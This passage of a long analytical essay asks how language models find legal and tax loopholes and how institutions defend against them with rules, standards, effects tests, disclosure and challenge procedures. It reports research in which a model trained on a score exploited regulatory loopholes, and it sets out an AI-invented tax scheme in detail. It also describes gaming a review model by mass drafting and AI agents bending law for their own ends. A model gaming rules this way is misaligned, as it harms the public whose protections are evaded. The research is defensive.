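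The answer key is also incomplete because it contains only loopholes that regulators noticed. About 13% of the trained model's distinct plans for the real regulations matched no amendment. Some of these may be new loopholes, and others may not work. The researchers did not test closed frontier models or any of the defences that institutions use, such as expert review or monitoring after a rule takes effect. Their results are good evidence that pressure to raise a score leads models to loopholes, but they can't show how much damage that would do outside a simulation.

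### Tax strategies on request

Other researchers have asked models for loopholes directly. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) turned 36 known American tax strategies into puzzles, most of them from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. Each took a tax lawyer at least nine hours to reconstruct, because the official descriptions omit details needed to copy the scheme.

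The researchers gave two 2024 models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. A tax expert graded the answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the strategy would work under the law supplied and was commercially realistic. OpenAI's o1-preview earned a 3 on 11 of the 36 puzzles and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 7.

One of o1-preview's successful strategies appears to be new, since the researchers searched court decisions and official documents and found no earlier description of it. In this strategy, a taxpayer becomes the largest participant in a common trust fund, an investment pool run by a bank. The fund makes two opposite bets, so that whatever it loses on one it gains on the other. It closes the losing bet first, while the taxpayer's share is large. Other participants then put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share before the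 fund closes the winning bet.

Suppose one bet loses $1 million and the other gains $1 million, and the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund when it takes the loss and 20% when it takes the gain. He deducts $900,000 and reports $200,000 of income, for a net deduction of $700,000, even though the fund broke even. Congress had restricted losses from paired bets like these, but the strategy avoids the restriction by closing both bets in the same tax year.

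Colgate's partnership had also changed hands between the gain and the loss, so the model's strategy combined its parts in a new way, but the general idea was decades old. The expert graded the strategy only under the law supplied with the puzzle, and a judge might well reject it under the economic substance doctrine.

Models were worse at telling good strategies from bad ones. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known strategy so that it could not work, then asked newer models whether the result was at least legally arguable. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20 of the 36 broken strategies, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and o3 accepted 12. The models' grades for complete strategies also agreed only weakly with the expert's. At least with those models, a client could get ideas cheaply but still had to pay a lawyer to check whether they worked.

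### Searching rules written as code

*Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* describes a different approach, in which a conventional planning program did the searching. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated a small set of corporate and tax laws into code. The program started with an American company that owned a patent. From there, the program could set up subsidiaries, license the patent to them or transfer it once. A language model only turned a user's plain-language descriptions into code.

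The program generated thousands of company structures and ranked the complete ones by profit after tax. All of them did business in the same four countries, with the same revenue in each. Their profits should have been nearly equal if the tax system treated equivalent businesses alike, but they fell into distinct groups. The researchers looked for rules that the most profitable group used unusually often.

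The most profitable structures used two provisions of Dutch tax law about 2.9 times each on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. Both provisions are part of the "Dutch sandwich", a well-known scheme in which royalties pass through a Dutch company to a tax haven. A second program searched for common patterns and found one in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it on to others.

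The scheme was already known, and the researchers had chosen the laws with it in mind. Comparing businesses that differ only in their paperwork is still useful, because it can expose a loophole that nobody has described. But someone first has to translate the law into code, and Fratrič and colleagues found that even the larger language models they tried did this poorly.

### Flaws in the rules themselves

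A loophole can also appear because part of a law doesn't work as its drafters thought. In *Legal Zero-Days* (2025), Sadler and Sherburn borrow the term "zero-day" from software, where it refers to a flaw that attackers discover before the developers do. A legal zero-day is a new discovery about how the law works that immediately causes serious disruption without a lawsuit, and the disruption takes weeks or months to repair.

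The main example dates from 2017, when Australians realized that several members of parliament were also citizens of other countries. The constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but many people hold a second citizenship through a parent without knowing it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and the crisis lasted about 18 months.

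To test models, Sadler and Sherburn had lawyers make small, plausible changes to existing laws that kept the laws from working as intended. In one puzzle, natural-sounding new definitions legalized much of the conduct the law was supposed to prohibit. Six models reviewed the altered laws as if checking a draft for parliament. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the flaw 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points.

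A journal version, *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026), tested models on nine puzzles from four countries. Every model failed on four of them, and detection rates for the other five ranged from 3% to 30%. The models could not search the internet, and Diakopoulos expects them to do much better when they can. They also date from mid-2025, and models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to how current ones would perform.

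More recently, Ringe and Folkerts (2026), in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, used language models to look for flaws in German government regulations, which ministries issue under powers that parliament gives them. The German constitution requires every regulation to cite the statute that authorizes it. Any provision that goes beyond the cited authority is void.

They report finding many previously unrecorded flaws in German law, and published only examples they thought would do little harm. In one example, the government amended its regulation on occupational diseases in July 2026 to make certain documents confidential. It apparently failed to cite the legal authority it needed, so the confidentiality rule may be void and people may be able to demand the documents.

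Unlike the loopholes in SocioHack, these flaws can be exploited without designing a plan that avoids a prohibition, because the prohibition may never have been valid. For an institution that relies on a constraint list, the effect is the same as if someone had deleted an item. Once the government knows about such a mistake, it can probably fix it fairly easily by reissuing the provision with the right citation.

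### Whether courts can keep up

Ringe and Folkerts argue that such flaws have done little damage so far because courts stop most exploits by interpreting the law sensibly, and because most flaws never come to light. They expect cheap legal reasoning to expose more flaws, and think lawmakers will need advanced AI to make legislation more robust. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who publicized the German examples in *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026), thinks the use of AI to find loopholes is at an early stage but definitely coming. The legal scholar Scott Shapiro argues in *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026) that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do, because they take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them.

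Considerable evidence supports the claim that courts reject schemes that exploit the wording of a rule. American judges disallowed Colgate's tax loss and Liberty Global's deduction, although both companies had followed the text closely. Many seemingly clever plans from a language model would probably fail in the same way. But the record is biased, because an exploit that nobody challenges produces no judgment. Courts are also slow. Oklahoma's registration deadline lasted 23 years before the Supreme Court struck it down.

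When loopholes become easier to find, enforcers may be unable to challenge as large a share of them, because they can bring only a limited number of cases. Suppose advisers sell 200 tax schemes a year and the tax authority can challenge 150 of them in court, leaving a quarter unchallenged. If language models raise the number of schemes to 2,000 and the authority can still bring only 150 cases, more than 92% go unchallenged.

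That calculation assumes that each judgment defeats one scheme. If each one defeated ten similar schemes, 150 cases would defeat 1,500 of the 2,000, and the unchallenged share would be back to a quarter. So the outcome depends heavily on how broadly judges rule. A ruling on the wording of one step would leave the scheme intact, as the weaker prohibitions in SocioHack did, while a ruling that covers the source of the profit could also defeat variants that no one has thought of yet.

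Cheaper searches for loopholes may matter more for small tax schemes than for large ones. Tax schemes have mostly involved large sums because, as McBarnet found, each has a high fixed cost. If a model reduced that cost from £50,000 to £500, a scheme that saved £10,000 would become worthwhile. A tax authority would rarely go to court over £10,000, but 100,000 such schemes would cost it £1 billion a year. Some small taxpayers might still hold back without a barrister's opinion to protect them.

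Courts can do less about flaws like those in Germany and Australia. A judge can read "reorganization" to exclude a sham, but would find it much harder to read a missing citation into a regulation when the constitution requires the citation. In these cases the courts themselves would have to enforce the flaw. Disputes over private rules, such as an airline's fare conditions, seldom reach a judge. The company rewrites its conditions, as SocioHack did with its prohibitions, and waits to see how customers respond.

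AI may also change the courts. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the law professor Noam Kolt expects AI agents to use contracts and lawsuits for their own purposes, and warns that legal doctrine could become both more brittle and easier for them to bend. Someone who can use a model to search for a loophole can also use one to search for the argument most likely to persuade a judge that the legislature intended the loophole.

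## Rules, standards and effects tests compared across the cases

Each institution in these cases eventually had to choose between adding items to its list and letting someone judge proposals more broadly. Much of the legal debate about that choice concerns cost, and the usual starting point is Kaplow's 1992 article on rules and standards.

### How often people will use the law

Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so the cheaper choice depends on how often people will use the law. The cost of applying a standard includes paying lawyers to guess what a judge will decide. If thousands of dry cleaners throw away the same solvent, it is cheaper to study the solvent once and publish a limit. For a chemical that turns up once in 20 years, the study would probably be wasted.

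Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s the costs of each use. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of uses exceeds

(R − S) / (s − r).

Suppose a tax rule costs $500,000 to write and $100 per transaction to apply, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $1,100 per transaction to apply. The rule is cheaper above 400 transactions. With 1,000 transactions, the rule costs $600,000 in total and the standard costs $1.2 million.

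Kaplow also distinguishes between when the law gets its content and how detailed it is. Rules are not necessarily cruder than standards, since drafters can write a detailed rule and a judge can apply a standard crudely. People often conclude that rules are crude because they compare a short rule with a subtle standard.

### How avoidance reverses the result

In a 1999 article, the law professor David Weisbach argued that this calculation can mislead in tax law, because the rule itself changes how often a transaction occurs. Drafters sensibly ignore a transaction that hardly anyone makes, but if the rule taxes it too lightly, advisers will sell it and it will become common. For example, few ordinary sellers would arrange to receive most of an uncertain price in the first year, but Merrill Lynch turned that pattern into a product, as in Colgate's partnership. Drafters of rules have to deal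 with every odd transaction that someone might exploit, whereas drafters of standards can leave them to a judge.

In the example, suppose advisers discover 20 unusual transactions that the rule taxes too lightly. Congress needs a new $40,000 provision for each, and each provision adds $7.50 to the cost of advice for every ordinary taxpayer, who has to check that it doesn't apply. Under the standard, the government takes five cases to court at $20,000 each, and the other schemes disappear because the people using them expect to lose.

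| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing it | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Applying it to 1,000 ordinary transactions | $100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Total without avoidance | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Writing 20 more provisions | $800,000 | $0 |
| Extra advice for ordinary taxpayers | $150,000 | $0 |
| Five court cases | $0 | $100,000 |
| Total with avoidance | $1,550,000 | $1,300,000 |

The standard is now cheaper, even before counting the tax that the government loses while it waits for each new provision. The number of transactions still matters, but the break-even point has risen from 400 to about 1,300. The result also depends on the five cases deterring everyone else. If the government had to litigate all 20 schemes, the standard would cost $1.6 million and the rule would again be slightly cheaper.

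Combining the two costs less than using either alone. If the government kept the original rule for ordinary transactions and added a standard only for abuse, the total would be $800,000. That would remain the cheapest choice unless fear of the standard made ordinary taxpayers spend more than $500 each on advice. Weisbach defended such broad anti-abuse provisions and doubted that disclosure requirements and penalties would stop tax shelters without such a provision. Kaplow accepts in his later survey, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), that tax schemes may make complexity unavoidable.

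### Braithwaite's binding principles

John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, developed another way to combine rules and principles in *Rules and principles* (2002). He thought rules give more certainty when the conduct is simple, stable and involves little money. He expected broad principles to give more certainty when it is complex, changing and lucrative, because people keep inventing cases that the rules don't cover. He argued that binding principles supported by non-binding rules would work better still. In a 2003 article on tax, he proposed that Parliament write detailed rules for common transactions. The principle would prevail whenever a scheme satisfied a rule but defeated the principle, so taxpayers could no longer rely on following the rule alone.

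The best evidence for the claim about certainty comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 standards so broad that critics called them motherhood statements. One required a "homelike environment", and another said that staff should respect residents' dignity. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, tested whether inspectors agreed in their ratings. In 50 homes, an independent nurse rated each standard at the same time as the official team, without discussing it with them. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.93, and they gave the same rating for a homelike environment in 88% of homes.

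American inspectors had far more precise instructions, with over 500 federal requirements by 1986 and often more than 1,000 with state rules included. In a Wisconsin study of 20 homes, state and federal teams agreed on only 8% of the 437 faults that either recorded. In Tennessee, a second team arriving a day later confirmed only a quarter of the regulations the first had cited.

Those percentages exaggerate the contrast. Suppose two teams check 100 regulations, and each cites four, with one in common. They agree on 94 of the 100, but on only one of the seven that either cited, or 14%. The Australian figure is closer in kind to the 94%, and the American ones to the 14%. Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly answer this by noting that Australian inspectors often failed homes and agreed about failures as readily as passes. Agreement was also much higher, at 58%, in an American study where both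 teams were present at once.

Their observations of inspectors at work are perhaps more persuasive. American teams could not check 1,000 requirements, so they formed a general impression and then looked for a regulation to fit it. One team passed a home on all its dietary rules because the food problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. Two weeks later, a dietician failed the home on many of those rules. A long list gave inspectors more discretion, since they could choose which item to cite and how severely. A constraint list that grows after every evasion could have the same effect on the people who review proposals.

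The study is weaker support for using principles against people who are trying to get around them, because nursing homes had helped negotiate the 31 standards and 93% of their directors of nursing had taken a course on them. Braithwaite and Braithwaite also suspected that inspectors from different states would disagree. They warn that standards can lead to "unchecked domination" without a community that shares the standards' aims, and tax advisers and the tax authority barely form such a community.

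Australia's Treasury began phasing in principles-based tax legislation, which Pinder, in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, expected to be more certain and less complex. By 2018 the idea had faded. Deutsch (2018), in *The old chestnut*, counted more than 400 pages on capital gains tax and more than 250 on fringe benefits. Australia's experience shows that principles are hard to introduce, but not how they would have performed. A British defence of the approach, *Improving (not perfecting) tax legislation*, argues against giving up the experiment too soon.

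In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, Ford concludes that principles are risky without an effective regulator behind them, though she still prefers them to a rush of new rules. Direct comparisons are scarce. A UK government study of goals-based and rules-based regulation found little empirical research and reported that most real systems mix the two.

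### The case against standards

Critics of standards in general complain about uncertainty, as critics of the tax doctrines do. Australia's general anti-avoidance rule depends on whether a taxpayer's dominant purpose was to obtain a tax benefit. It gives judges eight factors to consider but lets them decide how much weight each deserves. Critics have found the results so uncertain that *The world according to GAAR* (2012) analyses 95 cases statistically. Rules reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it, because *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach* points out that even very specific rules have borderline cases.

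Standards also give power to whoever applies them. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, thinks the usual arguments about certainty are overstated and treats rules mainly as a way to allocate power. The voting cases fit this view well. Mississippi's requirement of a "reasonable interpretation" of its constitution was a standard, and the registrars who applied it were the main means of keeping Black citizens off the rolls. They could have done less harm with a fixed pass mark on a published test.

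A court that applies a broad standard fairly may not keep doing so. After Fidesz enlarged Hungary's Constitutional Court and filled it with judges it chose, a broad duty to protect democracy would have restrained the government very little. Precise rules do not reliably solve this problem. In 2025, the U.S. Senate had an exact limit of $1.5 trillion on its tax title, and the majority got past it by letting a committee chairman choose the baseline.

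Standards can also discourage good proposals, especially unusual ones. Under Hanson's illustrative terms, a proposer pays $100,000 and receives $1 million if the policy passes. A new idea with a 15% chance of market approval therefore has an expected gain of $50,000. If a judge applying a vague standard would wrongly reject 40% of harmless proposals, the chance of passing falls to 9%, and the proposer can expect to lose $10,000. A proposal with a 60% chance of market approval would still be well worth submitting, so proposers would abandon the long shots first. Hanson wanted high rewards partly to attract ideas, and a vague standard would weaken that incentive.

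Language models might make standards easier to apply. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) surveys ways to guide AI systems by methods of legal interpretation where written rules give no answer, and an institution could use such a system as a reviewer. That would reduce s in Kaplow's formula, perhaps to almost nothing. But a proposer with the same model could test thousands of drafts and submit whichever one passed. Gaps in the standard would then be about as easy to find as gaps in a rule. Keeping the reviewing model secret would help, but it would also make decisions harder for honest proposers to predict.

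### The cases side by side

The table includes the main defence that followed each evasion, whether or not it worked.

| Case | What the proposers maximized | What the list covered | How they evaded it | How long that lasted | Defence that followed | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern voting laws | White control of elections, with no numerical metric | Racial bans on voting | Taxes, tests, deadlines and private primaries | 75 years in all | Federal approval before any change | Harmless changes had to wait too |
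| Tax shelters | Tax saved | Detailed definitions of taxable gains and losses | Paper losses and token contingencies | 16 years for contingencies in Britain | Tests of business purpose and economic substance | Years of doubt in borderline cases |
| Liberty Global | Tax saved | Tax consequences of each step | Steps that removed the tax only in combination | About 5 years until the first ruling | Judging the steps together | Doubt about routine reorganizations |
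| Hungary | Fidesz's hold on power | Features that reviewers expect of a democracy | Ordinary laws that reinforced one another | 16 years | Withholding EU money | Lost funding, and bargaining over its release |
| Bank conduits | Return on equity | Promises that required capital | Guarantees of less than a year | About 20 years | A leverage ratio that ignores risk weights | A reason to swap safe assets for risky ones |
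| Budget rules | Tax cuts and spending, within limits on the score | Six kinds of provision | Expiry dates and a new baseline | Since 2001 | Automatic spending cuts under a 2010 law | Little, because Congress reset the tally |
| SocioHack | A simulated score | Every loophole found so far | Old schemes adapted to new wording | Up to 65 loopholes in one system | More prohibitions | Possibly the loss of honest plans |

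The durations are not strictly comparable, since some cover a single device and others a whole campaign. Still, no public institution in the table stopped an evasion within a year or two, and the evasion in Hungary ended because voters chose another party.

Proposers who want the harm behave differently from those who are indifferent to it. Texas Democrats kept inventing ways to exclude Black voters because exclusion was their aim. Banks weren't trying to impose losses on taxpayers, and when Spain and Portugal removed the profit from conduits by requiring full capital for them, their banks sponsored none. An institution can often stop indifferent proposers by ensuring that a harmful proposal scores no higher than a harmless one. This will not stop hostile proposers, who will accept a lower score to do the harm.

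A purpose test can work only against people who had the forbidden purpose, so it is a poor defence against an indifferent optimizer. Tax law is a partial exception because the tax a company saves is money the Treasury loses. Even if the company is indifferent to the Treasury, a judge who finds that it meant to save tax has come close to finding the harm. If a proposer raises a welfare score by making protests unaffordable, finding that they meant to raise the score does not similarly point to the harm.

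Effects were also easier to measure in some cases than in others. Federal officials could compare the registration rates of Black and white adults, which made the effect of a literacy test hard to deny. But conduits had lost so little before 2007 that an effects test based on past losses would have approved them. For rare disasters, the test has to be based on a forecast of what would happen in a bad year.

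Tax authorities can judge late because money can repair most of the damage, and they can collect unpaid tax years later with interest and a penalty. Nobody could give I. W. Lane back the elections he missed in Oklahoma, and when Hungary's senior judges won the right to return, most found their posts filled. For harms like these, an institution needs to decide before a policy takes effect, even if it has less evidence then.

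### Constraints for a decision market

The constraint list for a decision market can mix different kinds of constraint. Rules work well where a proposal just inside the line is nearly harmless. For example, if policies may not take effect until 30 days after approval, a proposer gains little by waiting exactly 30 days. The same is true of fixed election dates and of a ban on changing the agencies that measure welfare. But the plan to run one bus a day showed that a proposal can obey a rule against closing bus lines and still do real harm. Rules are also better where the proposers' allies are likely to control the court, as long as those allies can't redefine the quantity in the rule.

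Standards suit harms that take too many forms to list but that money can repair. In the token projects that already use decision markets, the main example is an insider taking value out of the treasury, whether through a cheap buyout, an inflated contract or a transfer of intellectual property. A duty to deal fairly with token holders could cover all of these, and a court could order the insider to pay the money back. The market's terms would need to let bets stand after such an order, or traders would ignore the risk of one.

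Effects tests suit interests that can be measured and that a law can damage however it is worded, such as access to voting, peaceful assembly or transport. A missed election or protest is hard to make up for, so reviewers should apply the test to a forecast of a policy's effects before it is adopted. If the limit were a 5% reduction in peaceful protests, the insurance requirement in the futarchy example would fail, because it would prevent 600 out of 1,000 protests.

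Some interests, such as the independence of courts, fit none of the three approaches well. Judicial independence is hard to measure and slow to restore, and a standard would leave its protection to the judges under attack. Fixed terms and a fixed number of judges would help, but someone would also need to examine the combined effect of several lawful changes.

Proposers can also game the measure that an effects test relies on. Someone could organize hundreds of tiny protests to keep the total up while large marches became impossible, much as employers can game the four-fifths rule and banks gamed the expected-loss test. Proposers have less incentive to game this measure than the main metric, because they gain nothing by going beyond the threshold. But they will concentrate on proposals that just pass, and reviewers will have underestimated the harm of many of these.

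For example, suppose reviewers' estimates of lost protests have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A policy that would really prevent 8% of protests has about a 16% chance of appearing to meet the 5% limit. If a proposer submits ten variants and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.83.

Tightening the limit to 1% would cut the chance to about 1% per variant, but it would also reject more than a third of policies that prevent no protests. If the reviewers could halve their measurement errors, they could set the limit at 4.5%, keep the chance at about 1% and approve nearly every harmless policy.

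## Procedures for challenging a proposal before it takes effect

A challenge procedure lets someone other than the proposer contest a proposal before it takes effect. For example, preclearance let federal officials block a new voting rule in advance, and aides from both parties argue over budget bills before the Senate parliamentarian. Reviewers will forecast a policy's effects better if the people it would hurt can tell them what harm to expect.

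Anyone designing a challenge procedure has to decide who may challenge a proposal, what its proposers must disclose, who pays, who rules on the challenge, and what happens to the proposal in the meantime.

### Who may challenge

The simplest arrangement leaves challenges to official reviewers. Suppose they examine 1,000 proposals, 20 of which are evasive. They catch 90% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, so the number they flag is

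0.90 × 20 + 0.05 × 980 = 18 + 49 = 67.

Only 27% of the flagged proposals are evasive, because harmless proposals are much more common. If the institution rejected everything the reviewers flagged, it would lose 49 harmless proposals to stop 18 evasive ones. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, which takes much less work for 67 proposals than for 1,000. If a second team is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it will flag about 16 of the 18 evasive proposals again, but only two or three of the 49 harmless ones.

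To make the first team's flags more reliable, the institution should reduce false alarms. Halving them would raise the share of correct flags to 42%, while catching all 20 evasive proposals would raise it to only 29%.

The second team never sees the two evasive proposals that the first team missed, which is a good reason to let outsiders object too. Bus riders, for example, can tell immediately how a new timetable will affect them. But if only people who would be personally harmed may object, some harms will go unchallenged.

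GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, explains that taxpayers can generally sue over a tax rule only if it injures them in a specific and concrete way, such as by raising their taxes. A rule that gives away revenue injures nobody in that sense, so taxpayers generally can't sue over it. One outside expert told GAO that, because of this, the Treasury may write rules that lose revenue. GAO examined four rules and found that three had extended tax benefits to more people without any estimate of the lost revenue. That fits the expert's worry, but it doesn't show that fear of lawsuits was the cause.

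An institution can appoint someone to object on behalf of people who can't. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), already gets advance copies of some draft tax rules. But that office represents taxpayers, and the people who depend on the revenue lack a similar advocate.

### Thousands of comments

The other option is to let anyone comment. Before the Treasury and the IRS adopt a tax rule, they generally invite public comments and must consider every relevant point. Most proposed rules draw few comments. Half of ten proposed rules that GAO picked at random drew 11 or fewer. But a 2023 proposal on digital asset transactions drew 44,821, and one on a tax credit for clean hydrogen drew 29,989.

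Some commenters on the digital asset rule said they had used AI to write their submissions. Others complained that AI-written submissions were spamming the IRS and would drown out their own concerns. Nobody knows how many of the 44,821 comments came from AI, because the IRS has no way to identify them. Interest groups had increased the hydrogen comment total by an older method, giving templates to their members. Software can group near-identical letters, but AI words each comment differently even when they all make the same point, and officials have to consider every unique comment.

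IRS officials told GAO that they had enough staff and that the comments did not substantially change their timetable. At five minutes each, reading 44,821 comments takes about 3,700 hours, or two years of one person's work. An agency can manage that occasionally, but with ten times as many comments on several rules at once, it could easily overlook the one that identified a real harm. As of July 2026, the IRS had no policy for mass comments or AI-written ones, and GAO recommended that it adopt one.

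Sorting comments on a proposal by the claim they make would help more than trying to detect which ones AI wrote. If officials gave weight to the number of comments, whoever ran the most software would have the most influence. An institution could instead ask each commenter who would be harmed and how, then investigate each distinct answer once.

### What proposers must disclose

Challengers can't do much if they don't know how a proposal works. In 2004 the UK began requiring promoters, the firms that design and sell tax schemes, to describe certain schemes to HMRC within five days of specified events. HMRC gives each scheme a number, which its users must put on their tax returns. Before this requirement, HMRC might first learn of a scheme from a return that arrived many months after people had used it. Disclosing a scheme doesn't affect whether it is valid.

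Devereux, Freedman and Vella (2012), in *The Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes Regime*, collected the official figures in the table. The two columns do not match exactly because one uses years starting in April and the other uses years starting in June.

| Year | New schemes disclosed, excluding VAT | Disclosed schemes that led to a change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 607 | 224 |
| 2006–07 | 346 | 177 |
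| 2007–08 | 277 | 104 |
| 2008–09 | 130 | 40 |
| 2009–10 | 177 | 15 |
| 2010–11 | 118 | 9 |

The law can change soon after a disclosure, though figures for the usual delay are hard to find. The government can announce a change and apply it from the same day, leaving Parliament to pass it later. It did this on 15 September 2011 to stop a newly disclosed scheme involving overseas dividends, and the provision became law in 2012.

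HMRC says legal changes fell because later schemes were weaker and it could challenge them under existing law. The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012) gives some support to this, reporting that HMRC won 86% of its avoidance cases in court in 2011–12. But winning in court is slow, and HMRC still had 41,000 open cases about marketed schemes. The National Audit Office also found no evidence that people were using such schemes less.

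Disclosures kept falling, to 77 in the year to September 2013, according to Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013). Promoters have learned to avoid disclosing, but avoidance itself has probably declined too. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) estimates that marketed schemes for individuals cost about £0.5 billion a year, down from £1.5 billion in 2005–06.

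Promoters can avoid disclosing a tax avoidance scheme because the duty to disclose applies only if the scheme matches one of a list of descriptions, called hallmarks. Examples are a promoter's wish to keep the scheme secret from HMRC and an ability to charge a premium fee for it. Promoters redesign schemes to fall outside the hallmarks, or get a lawyer's opinion that no hallmark applies and later use it as an excuse. For years they risked little. Accountancy Age's *Seven fines in five years for undisclosed avoidance schemes* reports that the fines totalled £55,000.

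HMRC has since used new powers to force schemes onto the register, 48 of them by the end of 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026) reports that since March 2026 HMRC has not needed to go to court before fining people for failing to disclose. HMRC's *Tackling promoters of marketed tax avoidance* also includes a power to list particular arrangements that nobody may promote, but promoters will be able to design around this list too.

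The government may have caused some of the reluctance to disclose. Since 2014, HMRC has been able to make users of a disclosed scheme pay the disputed tax up front. This removes the benefit of delay, but it also gives promoters a strong reason to stay off the register. HMRC's *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes*, about schemes that pay workers through supposed loans, says the number of users stayed about the same after 2014. If disclosure brings an immediate cost, the penalty for hiding a scheme has to be larger than that cost.

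The United States has had the opposite problem, too many disclosures. American taxpayers must file a statement when they take part in a "reportable transaction", a term that covers several categories and includes many large losses. New York State's tax department alone received more than 28,000 statements for 2005 and 2006. Federal officials publicly pleaded with companies to stop reporting ordinary business deals. Most of the extra statements may have come from cautious taxpayers, but Devereux and colleagues point out that people can also disclose too much deliberately to overload the authority.

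Asking the proposer a short, specific question avoids some of this trouble. In the futarchy example, the rules could require the proposer of compulsory protest insurance to estimate how many organizers could not afford it. That figure would give a challenger a starting point, and a false answer would be grounds for cancelling the policy.

### Who pays

If a policy costs each of 1,000 bus riders $200 a year, they lose $200,000 a year in total, but no single rider will spend $20,000 to challenge it. One solution is to pay people whose challenges succeed and charge those whose challenges fail, so that they have a reason to pick good cases.

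Suppose a challenger stakes 10, which she loses if she is wrong. If she is right, she gets it back and wins 30. With a probability p of success, her expected gain is

30p − 10(1 − p) = 40p − 10,

so she should act only if p is above 25%. In general, the threshold is the stake divided by the sum of the stake and the reward. A designer can therefore choose how strong a case has to be before anyone brings it. Research costs raise the threshold. If she must spend 2 to investigate, she needs a 30% chance.

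A reward of three times the stake would suit the official review described above. In that review, a flagged proposal had a 27% chance of being evasive. That is just high enough to make a challenge worthwhile for someone who knows nothing else about the proposal and expects the judge to rule correctly. Anyone with better information could choose stronger cases.

Some blockchain organizations have used stakes in this way. Their members vote online on how to spend shared funds, and someone has to carry out the decision. With oSnap, a tool from the UMA project, anyone could post a bond and request a payment that members had approved. The payment went ahead unless someone posted a matching bond to dispute it within a set time. If someone did, holders of UMA's token voted on who was right, and the winner received part of the loser's bond. UMA (2023) gives an example with bonds of 10 units of a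 cryptocurrency, worth roughly $19,000 at the time.

With equal bonds, the threshold can't be lower than 50%. If the winner gets half of the loser's bond, it is

10 / (10 + 5) ≈ 67%.

That suited these disputes, which were about whether a payment matched the vote and the organization's rules, because anyone could check the answer and be nearly certain of it. It would not suit evasive proposals, because a challenger can seldom be two-thirds sure that a judge will agree that a proposal is harmful. If proposals can be challenged only for breaking the rules, every challenge to an evasive proposal will fail.

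UMA reported in 2023 that nobody had yet submitted a spurious payment through oSnap. The bonds may have deterred thieves, or few may have tried. *Integrate UMA's oSnap module*, a forum discussion at one organization, suggested testing whether anyone was watching. The window for challenges would start at 48 hours and shrink to 24 only after someone had submitted at least three invalid payments as a test and watchers had caught each within 12 hours. Any institution could test its reviewers in the same way by planting evasive proposals.

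UMA ended support for oSnap in December 2025 to concentrate on prediction markets. One user, CoW DAO, went back to having designated people sign off on payments (middleway.eth, 2025, *Disabling oSnap Module due to UMA Deprecation*). The closure is weak evidence about whether bonds work, but an institution that relies on an outside service for its safeguards needs a replacement ready.

### Who decides

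People with a stake in the outcome can try to influence whoever judges the challenge. A rich proposer can buy tokens if token holders vote, and members of a panel appointed by officials may come to see cases as the officials do.

The second worry applies to the advisory panel for Britain's general anti-abuse rule. HMRC must get the panel's opinion on a tax arrangement before it can make a final adjustment or impose a penalty under the rule. Neither side has to accept the opinion, according to ICAS's *Dirty dozen*, but the GAAR Advisory Panel (2018) notes that a court must take it into account. HMRC's commissioners appoint the panel's members, as the government's page *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* explains.

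The panel published its first opinion in August 2017. Stein (2022), in *First GAAR Advisory Panel Decision in Taxpayer's Favour*, reports that it published 20 opinions for HMRC before its first for a taxpayer. The members may issue separate opinions, but Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel*, written when 19 opinions had been published, found that they had always issued a single one.

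A score of 20 to 1 could be a sign of capture, meaning that the panel serves the authority it is supposed to check, but it could also result from HMRC choosing which cases to send. If HMRC referred only arrangements it was 95% sure were abusive, and the panel judged each one perfectly, HMRC would still win about 20 out of 21. A better test would include some cases that HMRC had considered and dropped, without telling the panel which they were.

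The procedure is a stronger reason for concern than the score. When many taxpayers have used much the same arrangement, HMRC can make a single "generic" referral. The GAAR Advisory Panel's *GAAR procedures for dealing with referred cases* says that there is then no provision for taxpayers to put their side to the panel. A panel that hears only from HMRC could misjudge the arrangement even if its members were completely independent.

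### What happens in the meantime

Someone is worse off while a challenge is being decided. British taxpayers could traditionally keep the money from a scheme until HMRC proved that the scheme didn't work. HMRC can now demand payment up front and, according to its guidance (HMRC, 2021), make provisional adjustments before the anti-abuse panel has finished. The blockchain tool went further and deleted a disputed proposal immediately, according to OpenZeppelin's (2023) review of its code.

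Whether to suspend a proposal depends on how the harm compares with the cost of delay. Suppose the institution suspends all 67 flagged proposals for a month, which costs $100,000 for each harmless one. The 49 harmless proposals lose $4.9 million in total. If each of the 18 evasive proposals would have done $1 million of lasting harm in that month, suspension prevents $18 million of it. The break-even harm is

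$4.9 million / 18 ≈ $272,000,

or about 2.7 times the cost of delaying a harmless proposal.

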